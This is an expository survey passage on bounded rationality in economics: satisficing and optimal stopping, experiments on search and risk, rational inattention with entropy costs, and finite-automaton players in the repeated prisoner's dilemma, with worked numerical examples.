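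### Satisficing as optimal search

Economists replied that searching uses time and other resources, so a rational agent stops when another look is no longer worth them. George Stigler's work on the economics of information made this argument popular from 1961. On this view, a satisficer is maximising after all, and the aspiration level is the solution to an optimal stopping problem.

Suppose offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each costs 0.02 to obtain, and the supply never runs out. An agent with an offer of $r$ in hand gains from one more draw only if the new offer exceeds $r$. The expected gain is

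$$\int_r^1 (x - r)\,dx = \frac{(1-r)^2}{2}$$

The agent should be indifferent about continuing when this gain equals the cost. Setting $(1-r)^2/2 = 0.02$ gives $r = 0.8$, so the best rule is to accept the first offer of at least 0.8. One offer in five qualifies, so the search takes five draws on average. The accepted offer averages 0.9 and the draws cost 0.1, which leaves a net value of 0.8.

Other standards in the same market do worse, though often not by much:

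| Lowest acceptable offer | Average draws | Average accepted offer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

An agent that guesses a standard of 0.6 gets most of what the optimiser gets. An agent that sets its standard too near the top loses more, because the expected number of draws grows without limit as the standard approaches the top.

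Simon knew about optimal stopping. The appendix to his 1955 paper derives the best acceptance price for the house-seller on any given day, which equals the price the seller can expect if the house stays unsold that day. The seller can calculate these prices by working backwards from a final day, when any offer is acceptable. If offers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and there is no search cost, the lowest acceptable offer is 0.5 one day before the end, 0.625 two days before and about 0.695 three days before. Simon pointed out that the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the distribution of future offers to do this.

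The economists' reply assumes that the agent knows the distribution of offers and the cost of each draw. Suppose offers run only from 0 to 0.75. The agent should then accept any offer above about 0.58. If it still believes in the wider range, it waits for 0.8, never sees it, and pays 0.02 a draw forever. Simon's less informed seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and lowers the price until somebody meets it. This does worse than the optimal rule when the distribution is known, but much better here. Simon makes the general point in the body of the paper that one could calculate the optimal degree of persistence if costs and payoffs were measurable, but an organism usually doesn't know these costs. Working out the 0.8 also takes thought, and including that thought in the calculation raises the same question again.

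Still, most economists took the version with costs. It let them keep their mathematics, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it suited Milton Friedman's view that a model may treat people *as if* they maximise without describing how they decide. Satisficing also gave weaker predictions. A modeller who can choose the aspiration level afterwards can explain nearly any choice, and Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which a chess player examines moves. Many economists also study people mainly to explain markets, so they have little reason to model a buyer's search in detail unless it changes prices or quantities. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon was still complaining that most people studying how decisions are really made came from outside economics, and that some distinguished economists preferred it that way.

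### Watching people search

Final choices alone rarely show whether somebody satisficed, since a person who stopped early may have been lucky. For *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin designed an experiment that recorded each choice as it formed. Each option was an amount of money written in words as additions and subtractions, such as "four plus eight minus four" for $8. Everybody wants more money, so the experimenters knew which option was best. The lists had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option took three or seven operations to work out.

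When only the final choice counted, people missed the best option about 7% of the time when choosing among ten simple sums and about 65% of the time with forty complicated ones. In the other version, participants could change their selection as often as they liked over two minutes, and the computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment. This gave them a reason to always keep the best option found so far selected, so the sequence of selections showed how their search progressed.

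Most participants moved from lower sums to higher ones, as they would if they examined options one by one, and many stopped once they had found a sum above some reservation level. Both patterns fit Simon and Stigler equally well. The difference lies in how that level responds to the length of the list. If each look has a fixed cost and earlier options remain available, the optimal level doesn't depend on how many options are left. In the example above, it is 0.8 whether five or five hundred remain. The participants' levels rose with the length of the list, contrary to this simple cost model.

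### Expected utility in polynomial time

Search models usually assume that an agent can learn an option's value by inspecting it. But many choices involve parts that interact, and these choices are hard because the parts can be combined in so many ways. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022), Modibo Camara asked which choices an agent can make if it must decide in polynomial time and choose consistently with expected utility.

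Suppose the leader of an expedition sends ten scouts to look for water and chooses one of two routes for each. The expedition survives if at least one scout finds water, so a second discovery adds nothing. Choosing the best routes is NP-hard in general, because it includes the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible. Each scout stands for a variable, the scout's two routes stand for "true" and "false", and each site stands for a clause. A route passes a site if the route's value satisfies that clause. If every site is equally likely to have the water, the probability of survival is the share of clauses satisfied.

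The problem becomes easy if utility simply adds up over the parts:

$$u(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x_i)$$

The leader can then choose each scout's route without thinking about the others. Economists call this narrow bracketing and had usually treated it as a mistake, as when someone insures a phone without considering the rest of their finances. Camara proved that a polynomial-time agent whose choices obey expected utility has to choose essentially in this way, apart from limited interactions between parts of the decision. So behavior that looks like a psychological quirk may be the only way for such an agent to remain consistent.

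Consistency can greatly reduce the agent's chance of success. Suppose there is water at exactly one of eleven sites. Every scout can reach a shared site, which has the water with probability 0.1, and each scout can instead go to a private site, which has it with probability 0.09. A leader who brackets narrowly compares 0.1 with 0.09 ten times and sends all ten scouts to the shared site, so the expedition survives with probability 0.1. Another leader assigns the scouts one after another, each time choosing the site that adds the most to the total probability of finding water. The first scout goes to the shared site and the other nine go to their private sites, so the expedition survives with probability $0.1 + 9 \times 0.09 = 0.91$.

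The second method is fast, and it always achieves at least half of the best possible probability. But no single utility function accounts for all the choices it makes across different problems, so an outside observer testing the axioms would call this leader irrational. Camara concludes that an agent with limited computing power can be better off by its own standards if it gives up looking rational. This is a reason not to impose the old consistency axioms by default when adapting an ideal agent into a bounded one. The claim that the scouts' problem is hard assumes only that P ≠ NP.

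In Camara's setting the difficulty comes from large menus. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, found that choosing optimally can be hard even with two actions and two signals. The agent in this model knows how a signal arises, as an investor might know a company's accounting procedures, but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state of the world. If no action is best in every state, no polynomial-time method always makes the Bayes-optimal choice, assuming that P differs from PP, a class that includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

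Accepting a slightly worse choice makes the computation easier by less than one would expect. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 1 if it rains. Always carrying it earns at least 60% of the best achievable payoff. By Liu's theorem, no deterministic polynomial-time rule can guarantee even 61% after every possible signal, however obscure, unless P equals NP. But if the agent may fail occasionally and there are not too many possible signals, it can get close to the optimum by simulating the process many times. In an economic model, then, a person who ignores a complicated disclosure and does the usual thing isn't necessarily lazy.

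### Lotteries with the risk removed

People's choices between gambles depart from expected utility in regular ways. They tend to pay too much for a small chance of a prize and too little for a large chance, and losses seem to weigh more heavily on them than equal gains. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes these patterns with a curve that overweights small probabilities and a value function that is steeper for losses than for gains. Researchers have often read these curves as describing what people want.

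Ryan Oprea tested another explanation in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). Participants saw each lottery as a set of 100 boxes, one of which the computer would open at random to determine the payment. Ten boxes might hold $25 each, for example, and the rest nothing. Oprea also offered a "mirror" of each lottery, which had the same boxes but paid a hundredth of their total contents. The mirror of this example pays exactly $2.50. It involves no risk, so attitudes to risk cannot explain why someone would value it at any other amount, but working out its value takes the same arithmetic as valuing the lottery.

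Participants misvalued the mirrors in the same directions as the lotteries, and often by as much. They acted as if they were overweighting small probabilities and avoiding losses, even though the mirrors involved no probabilities and no possible losses. People with larger distortions in one task tended to have larger distortions in the other. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour that prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated things.

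Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu disputed this in a 2025 comment. Many participants had made mistakes on questions testing whether they understood the instructions, and may have taken the mirrors for lotteries. Those who answered these questions correctly valued the mirrors about right and still showed the usual pattern for lotteries. Confusion among some participants can also distort the averages. If four-fifths of participants value a $2.50 mirror correctly and the rest answer at random between $0 and $25, the average is $4.50. For a mirror worth $22.50, the average is $20.50. Small amounts then look overvalued and large ones undervalued even if nobody behaves as prospect theory describes, and the median participant values both mirrors correctly.

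Dropping everyone who failed the questions removes the people who find such tasks hard, and on Oprea's account these are the people who should make the errors. The critics' better evidence is that participants who understood the mirrors still misvalued lotteries. Either these people have unusual attitudes to risk, or a lottery is hard to value in some way that a mirror isn't. An experiment that told participants each lottery's average payoff would help separate these explanations. Oprea's results show that the pattern can appear without risk, but they don't show how much of the pattern in ordinary lotteries has the same cause.

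### What the ideal had hidden

The expected-utility maximiser always chooses what it prefers, so an economist can infer its preferences from its choices. This inference fails when attention is limited. Suppose a diner picks soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup, but picks soup when all three are on the menu. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) work through an abstract version of this case in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*. The diner may like soup best but overlook it when the only alternative is pasta, or may like soup least but notice nothing else when soup and salad are both available. Both accounts fit all four choices, but soup is the best meal to serve under the first and the worst under the second.

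In the two experiments Akgün and Gerasimou analysed, which involved four or five options and no risk, most people's choices fitted an ordinary ranking perfectly. Among the rest, models of limited attention explained the choices of more people than models in which the chooser first draws up a shortlist, but the attention models would also have fitted more sets of random choices. Anyone who limits an agent's attention in a model therefore has to specify what attracts it, or the model will fit too many possible patterns of choice.

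The modeller also gives the ideal agent its list of options. Simon distinguished the actions available to an organism from the ones it considers. He gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could calculate. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the list and tried to invent other actions that depended less on the uncertain event. A maximising model has no step for inventing actions, because it starts with a complete list.

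## Charging the agent for information: rational inattention

Simon's agent saves effort by stopping early. Economists who wanted to keep optimisation instead treated attention as the scarce resource. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models an agent whose observations reach its decisions only through a communication channel of limited capacity, like a slow telephone line. The agent chooses what to send through the channel and ignores the rest. Most later models replace the fixed capacity with a penalty, subtracting from the agent's utility in proportion to the uncertainty it removes. Unlike a house-seller, who learns everything about one offer at a time, this agent can choose what to learn about and how precisely.

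### The price of removing uncertainty

Entropy measures how uncertain an agent is. If the agent gives each state of the world $\omega$ the probability $g(\omega)$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_\omega g(\omega) \ln g(\omega)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has 0.056. Observing something lowers entropy on average, and the average reduction is the mutual information between the state and the observation. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) motivates this measure with an agent that loses a fixed amount of utility for every yes-or-no question it asks. If it asks efficiently, the expected number of questions is proportional to the mutual information.

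An optimal agent never pays to distinguish two signals that lead it to the same action. We can therefore describe its whole plan by the chance $P(a \mid \omega)$ that it takes action $a$ in state $\omega$. The agent chooses these chances to maximise

$$\sum_\omega g(\omega) \sum_a P(a \mid \omega)\, u(a,\omega) - \lambda I, \qquad I = \sum_\omega g(\omega) \sum_a P(a \mid \omega) \ln \frac{P(a \mid \omega)}{P(a)}$$

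where $u$ is the payoff, $\lambda$ is the price of a nat, and $P(a)$ is the chance of action $a$ averaged over all states. Matějka and McKay proved that the best plan has the form

$$P(a \mid \omega) = \frac{P(a)\, e^{u(a,\omega)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\, e^{u(b,\omega)/\lambda}}$$

The prior weight $P(a)$ is the probability, before the agent learns anything, that it will take the action. The agent chooses this weight, unlike a belief about the world, and the weight must equal the average probability that the rule gives the action. If all the weights are equal, the rule becomes the logit formula, which economists had long used to describe consumers' choices. They usually derived it by assuming that tastes were random and followed a particular distribution that nobody had a good reason for.

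Suppose a box holds mostly red or mostly blue balls, with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 for naming the right colour. If it is right with probability $p$, its net value is

$$p - \lambda\,[\ln 2 + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)]$$

The agent gains from more accuracy until the marginal cost, $\lambda \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, reaches the marginal benefit of 1. This gives $p = e^{1/\lambda}/(1+e^{1/\lambda})$, which matches the general rule.

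| Price $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Information (nats) | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, certainty would cost 0.35 and leave a net value of 0.65, which is better than guessing but worse than stopping at 88% accuracy. The 0.33 nats the agent acquires are about half a yes-or-no question. Half a question makes sense only as an average over many decisions, so the justification based on counting questions suits repeated choices better than single ones.

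The starting belief affects how the agent distributes its errors. If the agent believes red has a probability of 75%, it is still 88% accurate overall at $\lambda = 0.5$, but it is right 97% of the time when the box is red and only 60% of the time when it is blue. If it believes red has a probability of 90%, it doesn't look and always says red. This is sensible if the 90% is correct. If the colours are actually equally common, the agent is wrong half the time and gathers no information that might reveal its mistake.

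### Do people pay attention this way?

Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, showed how to test the general theory without knowing what information costs. The test uses data on how often people take each action in each state, and it has two conditions. The first is that people could not do better by switching actions, given the information their choices reveal. The second is that they could not raise their total payoff across several problems by swapping the information they used among those problems. Anyone who meets both conditions behaves as if information has some cost, though that cost need not be proportional to mutual information.

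*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) applied these conditions to people looking at 100 red and blue balls on a screen. Participants had no time limit, so anyone could count the balls. In one experiment, either 49 or 51 were red, with equal probability. A safe option gave 50 points towards the chance of a prize. A second option gave, for example, 40 points if 49 balls were red and 55 if 51 were, so there was little reason to count. The experimenters then added a third option that gave 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This made counting worthwhile, and people who concluded that there were 51 red balls could then take the second option. When 51 balls were red, the second option's share of choices rose from 28.3% to 55.6%. Random tastes or a fixed amount of perceptual noise cannot explain the increase, because under those accounts a new option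 can only draw choices away from the old ones.

In a second experiment, the reward for naming the right state varied from 5 to 95 points. For this simple task, Caplin and Dean's conditions require only that people do better than chance and become no less accurate as the reward rises. Accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, and 81% of participants showed no significant violation of either condition. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that the test is undemanding, but it supports the idea that people adjust their attention to the size of the reward.

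Mutual-information costs did much worse. Accuracy of 67% for a reward of 5 points implies a $\lambda$ of about 7 points. An agent with that $\lambda$ would make fewer than one error in 100,000 trials for a reward of 95 points, but the participants were wrong a quarter of the time at that reward. Averaging over people with different costs could account for some of this gap, but individuals showed the same tendency. In 221 comparisons between reward levels, accuracy increased significantly more slowly than predicted 66 times and significantly faster only eight times.

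In another experiment, people looked at a screen of red and blue balls and judged which colour was more common, while the number of red balls varied around 50. Under mutual-information costs, they should make as many errors with 51 red balls as with 60, because the same answer pays the same amount in both cases. They made more errors near 50. The two cases might be equally easy for someone who could ask which colour is more common, but people looking at a screen find it harder to judge when the numbers are close.

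The results on prior beliefs were mixed. Dean and Neligh used each participant's choices at even odds to predict the odds at which that person would stop looking, as the agent above does at 90%. Of those predicted to stop, between 27% and 35% always chose the likelier state, compared with at most 13% of those predicted to keep looking. People were therefore more likely to stop when predicted to, but most did not do so consistently.

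Sims's original assumption of a fixed capacity also has trouble explaining how people respond to rewards. Within a single problem, a capacity limit and a suitable price on information lead to the same choices. They differ when the stakes change, because an agent with a fixed capacity cannot process more information when the reward rises. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the data from the 5-to-95-point experiment. At 5 points per correct answer, participants earned an average of 3.34 points. With the accuracy they showed when the reward was 40, they would have earned 3.55. If their capacity were fixed, that accuracy would have been available at 5 points too, and they should have used it. The paper found similar failures of the fixed-capacity model when people counted balls or identified shapes, but no strong evidence of one when people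 judged angles, where extra effort may not help. A designer choosing between a capacity limit and a price should therefore find out whether the agent could do better by trying harder.

### Why firms miss inflation

Macroeconomists adopted rational inattention partly because of a puzzle about prices. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a review of the field, reports that half of US consumer prices outside housing last less than 3.7 months and that the average change is about 10%. Yet the overall price level responds slowly to monetary policy, and it isn't obvious why firms that can change prices so often take so long to react.

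Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's explanation is that managers mostly watch their own markets. Suppose a manager loses profit in proportion to the square of the pricing error, and shocks follow a normal distribution. The price then responds on average by a fraction $\xi$ of the ideal amount, where

$$\xi = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2ra^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shock, $a$ is how much the ideal price moves with the shock, and $r$ scales the loss from errors. If $\lambda/(2ra^2) = 1$, the manager passes on 95% of a local shock with variance 20, half of an economy-wide shock with variance 2, and none of any shock with variance 1 or less.

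US data on prices by sector fit this account. Prices respond faster to sectoral shocks than to aggregate ones. The more volatile a sector's conditions, the faster its prices respond to sectoral shocks and the more slowly they respond to aggregate ones. In a survey in New Zealand, managers knew more about the economy if they faced more competitors or expected to change their prices soon.

But the formula treats watching the firm's own market and watching the economy as separate activities. In the purest version of the theory, the manager could learn about the best price directly and would respond to both kinds of shock by the same fraction. The separation is plausible, and Maćkowiak and colleagues report similar results when managers follow sales or the wage bill instead. Other theories in which people choose how closely to watch each shock make the same predictions, so the price data are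 better evidence that people choose what to attend to than that mutual information measures the attention they use.

### The agent designs its attention for free

The main objection to the theory is that it reduces the agent's payoff for acquiring information but not for working out which information to acquire. Suppose there are 30 yes-or-no facts and two actions. An ideal agent that sees the facts has to find the better action only for the state that occurs. A rationally inattentive agent has to choose, before it looks at anything, the probability of taking each action in each of the roughly one billion possible states. Matějka and McKay's formula reduces this to finding one prior weight for each action, but in general the agent must still average over all the states to find the weights.

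The charge also doesn't reflect how much computation the information requires. A signal with two possible values carries at most 0.693 nats, so the charge for it is always small, yet Liu's theorem in the previous section shows that choosing optimally after such a signal can be intractable. Rational inattention gives the agent the table of signal probabilities that Liu's agent lacks, without charging for the computation needed to construct it. The "mirrors" in Oprea's experiment show the same problem more simply. Once participants have read what is in the boxes, there is no uncertainty left to charge for, but people still get the value wrong.

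Defenders reply that people only behave *as if* they had solved the problem. Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest that someone who makes the same kind of decision repeatedly can work out once what to look at and then reuse the answer, or learn it from experience. For example, a personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows where to look. They concede that a driver is unlikely to pick out the most useful information when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins.

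Simple procedures can also produce the optimal pattern. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) describes results by Hébert and Woodford and by Morris and Strack showing that, for suitable costs, gathering evidence step by step leads to the same choices as the all-at-once model. In the box example, the agent could keep looking until it was 88% sure of either colour. It would need to track only one number, although something would still have to set the threshold.

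The as-if reply is reasonable for stable, familiar decisions. It is weaker when economists use the theory to predict the effects of a policy change, because people's old habits of attention may no longer be best and people have had little time to learn new ones. A modeller who relies on this reply should say how the agent learns its plan and how long that takes.

Dean and Neligh got a better fit by changing the cost function so that nearby states are harder to distinguish and accuracy responds less steeply to rewards. *Experimental Cost of Information* (2022) raises a different criticism, that costs which depend on the agent's beliefs often conflict with a basic model in which running experiments is costly. Under mutual information, for instance, the same perfect test costs 0.693$\lambda$ for someone with even odds but only 0.056$\lambda$ for someone already 99% sure. This is a particular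 problem in games, where beliefs depend on what the other players do.

Two recent extensions of the theory still assume that the agent finds its best plan without effort. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, adds a cost of identifying the options, so an agent can end up with an inferior product without having deliberately chosen it. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) estimates the cost of information from choices and lets it vary with circumstances, even falling to zero. Spurlino, however, found that players in a laboratory game had difficulty predicting what information their opponents would gather, and called for combining rational inattention with a theory in which strategic thinking is also costly.

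### What the ideal had hidden

An agent that must spend effort to get information may choose to remain ignorant of things an ideal agent with free information would find out, and that choice can affect other people. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe field experiments in which employers and landlords received applications with links to a résumé or personal website, and researchers recorded who opened them. Employers, who reject most applicants, paid less attention to those from negatively stereotyped groups, while landlords, who accept most applicants, paid more attention to those from such groups, looking for reasons to refuse. Both patterns reduce the group's chances, and giving employers more information about each applicant may not help if they choose not to read it.

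The ideal also predicts some behaviour that is not evidence of perfect rationality, because agents with limited capacity show it too. Economists derive from maximisation the law that people buy less of a good when its price rises, once they have been compensated for the lost purchasing power. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, derives the same law for a consumer with limited information capacity, whose choices follow an exponential rule like Matějka and McKay's. The law still holds if arbitrary numbers replace the consumer's preferences in that rule. The consumer's choices approach those of a perfect maximiser as capacity grows without limit.

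Finally, *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) shows that when information has a cost, the best way to gather it leads to random choices. An ideal agent with a single best option always takes it, so under that model random choice looks like error or changing taste. In the example with the box, the marginal cost of accuracy grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, so the agent never gathers enough information to be certain. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it names the wrong colour 12% of the time, even though its preferences never change and it always gives the answer that is more likely given its information.

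## Limiting the machine that plays: game theory

Simon's house-seller and Sims's inattentive agent each choose in an environment that their decisions do not affect. In a game, each player's best choice depends on what the others can do. A limit on one player's memory can therefore change every player's behaviour, and sometimes it leaves all of them better off. Game theorists have bounded players mainly by limiting the size of the machine that carries out a strategy, or by reducing a player's payoff according to the computation the machine performs.

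### Tit for tat in two states

Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma. The economist Ariel Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, gives a player these payoffs for each round:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting always earns one point more than cooperating, but two defectors get 1 each and two cooperators get 3.

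A finite automaton is a simple machine that can play this game repeatedly. It has a finite set of states $Q$, a starting state, a rule $f$ that assigns a move to each state, and a rule $g$ that picks the next state from the current one and the other player's move. In round $t$ the machine plays $f(q_t)$, sees the other player's move $b_t$, and goes to

$$q_{t+1} = g(q_t, b_t)$$

Its size is its number of states, which are its only memory.

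The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A machine that plays it needs two states, one that cooperates and one that defects. It starts in the first, and after every round it goes to the state that matches the other player's last move. Permanent defection needs only one state. A machine that can respond differently to every sequence of moves the other player might make in ten rounds needs $1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^9 = 1{,}023$ states.

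### Too few states to count the rounds

Suppose two unlimited players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. Nothing follows the last round, so both defect in it. That leaves no reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. In every equilibrium the players defect throughout and score 100 points each, although they would have scored 300 each if both had always cooperated.

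A player facing tit for tat can score more than 300 only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which earns 301. Defecting earlier gains one point but then loses at least two. Because the tit-for-tat player makes the same move in every round, the other player has to count rounds to know when to defect. If its machine were in the same state in two of the first 99 rounds, it would loop and never defect, so the plan needs 100 states. If both players must use between 2 and 99 states, neither can carry out the plan, and tit for tat against itself is an equilibrium. The University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general rule that the same result holds for any cap below the number of rounds. Permanent defection by both players is also still an equilibrium, so the cap makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

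Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) goes much further. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, restates the theorem as follows. For any whole number $k$, if the number of rounds $T$ is large enough and both caps lie between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$, some equilibrium has an average payoff within $1/k$ of full cooperation. With $k = 3$, the caps can be as large as $T^3$, which is far more states than a machine needs to count to the last round.

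Cooperation survives in these games because the players use up each other's spare memory. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis built such an equilibrium in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality* (1994), which the Illinois slides outline:

1. Each player opens with a random sequence of $d$ moves, called a business card.
2. The players spend the next $d$ rounds evening out any difference in score that the cards caused.
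3. They cooperate for a long stretch. Then each plays back a combination of the two cards, for example cooperating where the cards match and defecting where they differ. They repeat this step until the game ends.
4. If either player makes a wrong move, the other defects forever.

To pass the memory test, a machine needs separate states for each of the $2^d$ cards the other player might have shown. If the players choose $d$ well, no states are left for counting rounds.

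This also explains how large the cap can be. Filling a million states takes cards of at most about 20 moves, since $2^{20}$ is about a million, and in a game of 10,000 rounds the exchange barely lowers the players' payoffs. But if the cap grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the cards take up a fixed share of the game or all of it. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that near-full cooperation is possible for every cap that grows more slowly than exponentially, and *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that only one of the two caps needs to grow that slowly. Neyman adds that once both caps exceed $e^{cT}$, for a suitable constant $c$, only the original equilibria remain. In the 100-round game, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ states are enough to carry out any strategy.

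*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that patterns designed to exhaust a machine break down when there is noise, because a single slip while playing back a card would set off permanent defection. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, add that such complicated strategies don't seem to explain satisfactorily why ordinary people cooperate. The equilibrium with a cap below 100 states uses a much simpler strategy, but people can count to 100. More plausibly, they would rather not keep track, which a model can represent by reducing a player's payoff for using memory.

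Caps on the number of states also show how much a bigger machine helps in a game of pure conflict. In matching pennies, one player wins a point if two coins match and the other wins it if they differ. A player with $n$ states can secretly draw a random sequence of $n$ moves and repeat it. Neyman describes Elchanan Ben-Porath's theorem that an opponent gains almost nothing from a larger machine unless the machine's size is exponential in $n$. But with somewhat more than $2^n$ states, which is over $10^{18}$ when $n = 60$, the opponent can eventually win nearly every round.

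### Paying for every state

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, penalized states instead of capping their number. The players repeat the game forever and care first about their average payoff. If two machines earn the same average, the players prefer the one with fewer states.

Two tit-for-tat machines now cooperate forever and never enter the state that defects, so either player can save the fee by removing that state. But a machine without it always cooperates, so the other player can switch to permanent defection and earn 4 per round. Any fee, however small, therefore makes unstable a pair that was stable under a cap. The same happens with the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever.

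A threat can survive if the machine also uses the state that carries it out for something else. In Rubinstein's later article, two players each use a machine with a "show-off" state, which defects, and a cooperative state. Each machine starts in the show-off state and switches to the cooperative one only after the other player has defected too. If the other player defects after that, the machine returns to the show-off state. Two such machines defect in the first round and then cooperate forever, so each player earns an average of 3. Against one of them, a player who always cooperates earns 0, and a player who always defects earns 1 and 4 in turn, or 2.5 on average. Either player would therefore earn less with a one-state machine.

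The 1986 paper excluded even this arrangement, because it let players replace their machines during the game. The show-off state is no longer used after the first round, so a player would drop it. Under that stricter rule, the players either defect permanently or repeat a cycle in which they take turns exploiting each other.

Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, removed the stricter rule and still found that most equilibria disappear, because a player can use the other's moves to keep time. If the first player changes move between two rounds and the second doesn't, the second doesn't need separate states for those rounds, since the first player's change shows when to go on. In equilibrium, therefore, the players must always change moves together. A cycle can mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or one kind of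 one-sided exploitation with the other, but it can't combine outcomes from both pairs.

For example, the players might repeat a cycle of eight rounds in which both cooperate four times, only the second defects three times, and only the first defects once. Their average payoffs are 2 and 3. When there is no penalty for using more states, the threat of permanent defection can sustain this cycle in equilibrium. By the folk theorem, it can also sustain any other feasible averages that give each player more than it can guarantee itself. With any penalty on states, however small, no equilibrium gives averages of 2 and 3, a change that Abreu and Rubinstein call a "striking discontinuity".

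The result depends on each player choosing a machine without randomising. Hernández and Solan (2014) proved in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* that if using memory lowers a player's payoff but players can choose their machines at random, the full range of payoffs is possible again. Modellers who add a small penalty should therefore check whether its effect survives when the players randomise.

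### A machine that is easy to run and hard to choose

These models limit the machine but not the player's search for it. Rubinstein notes that he leaves out the effort of working out the best rule of behaviour, which can be much greater than the effort of following it.

Suppose the second player draws one of $m$ machines at random, one for each clause of a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables. Every machine defects for the first $n$ rounds and treats the first player's moves as values for the variables, with "cooperate" for true and "defect" for false. If these values satisfy the machine's clause, it cooperates forever. Otherwise it defects forever. The first player's best plan is to spend $n$ rounds playing out a good set of values and then always defect. If the values satisfy a share $s$ of the clauses, the expected long-run average is

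$$4s + 1(1-s) = 1 + 3s$$

A machine with $n + 1$ states can carry out this plan by looking up just one move per round. But choosing the best machine is NP-hard because it means satisfying as many clauses as possible, the same problem Camara's leader faced when sending out scouts.

The difficulty remains even for a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, which has unlimited memory. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) proved that in games including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best reply that a Turing machine can play.

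### Charging for computation

Halpern and Pass start from a simpler game. A player sees a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining earns $1. An ideal player always answers correctly, however long the number is. Most people would take the dollar once finding the answer took more effort than the extra dollar was worth.

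In their general model, each player chooses a Turing machine. A player's utility depends on everyone's moves and on how complex the machines are when they run on their inputs. Complexity can mean running time, memory, the length of the program, or the effort of switching from a familiar strategy to a new one.

Equilibria can then disappear. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and suppose each player loses 1 point for computing a fixed move and 2 for computing a random choice. If both players choose each move with probability one-third, each expects $0 - 2 = -2$. Either could switch to always playing rock and expect $0 - 1 = -1$. A player using any other random strategy can also gain by switching, because the strategy's expected score before the deduction is an average of the scores of the fixed moves. At least one fixed move therefore scores as well, and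 its deduction is smaller. In an equilibrium, both players would have to use fixed moves, but at least one of them wouldn't be winning and could switch to the move that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, and the same is true if the extra deduction for randomising is as small as 0.001.

Penalizing only long computations causes a similar problem. Suppose the first 10,000 steps carry no penalty and the players' only source of randomness is a fair coin. A machine that tosses the coin at most $T$ times can produce only probabilities of the form $m/2^T$, and one-third isn't among them. It can come extremely close by tossing twice, assigning a move to each of three results, and starting again if both tosses are tails. The game then has an approximate equilibrium with a tiny error, but no exact one.

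Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium always exists if randomising is free, the players choose from a finite list of non-random machines, and they have finitely many possible pieces of private information. In the proof, subtracting each machine's running cost from its payoff leaves an ordinary finite game over machines, to which Nash's theorem applies, and a computer can draw a machine with the required probabilities. Free randomising is a more plausible assumption if the probabilities describe the other players' beliefs about which fixed machine someone has chosen, because then nobody has to randomise.

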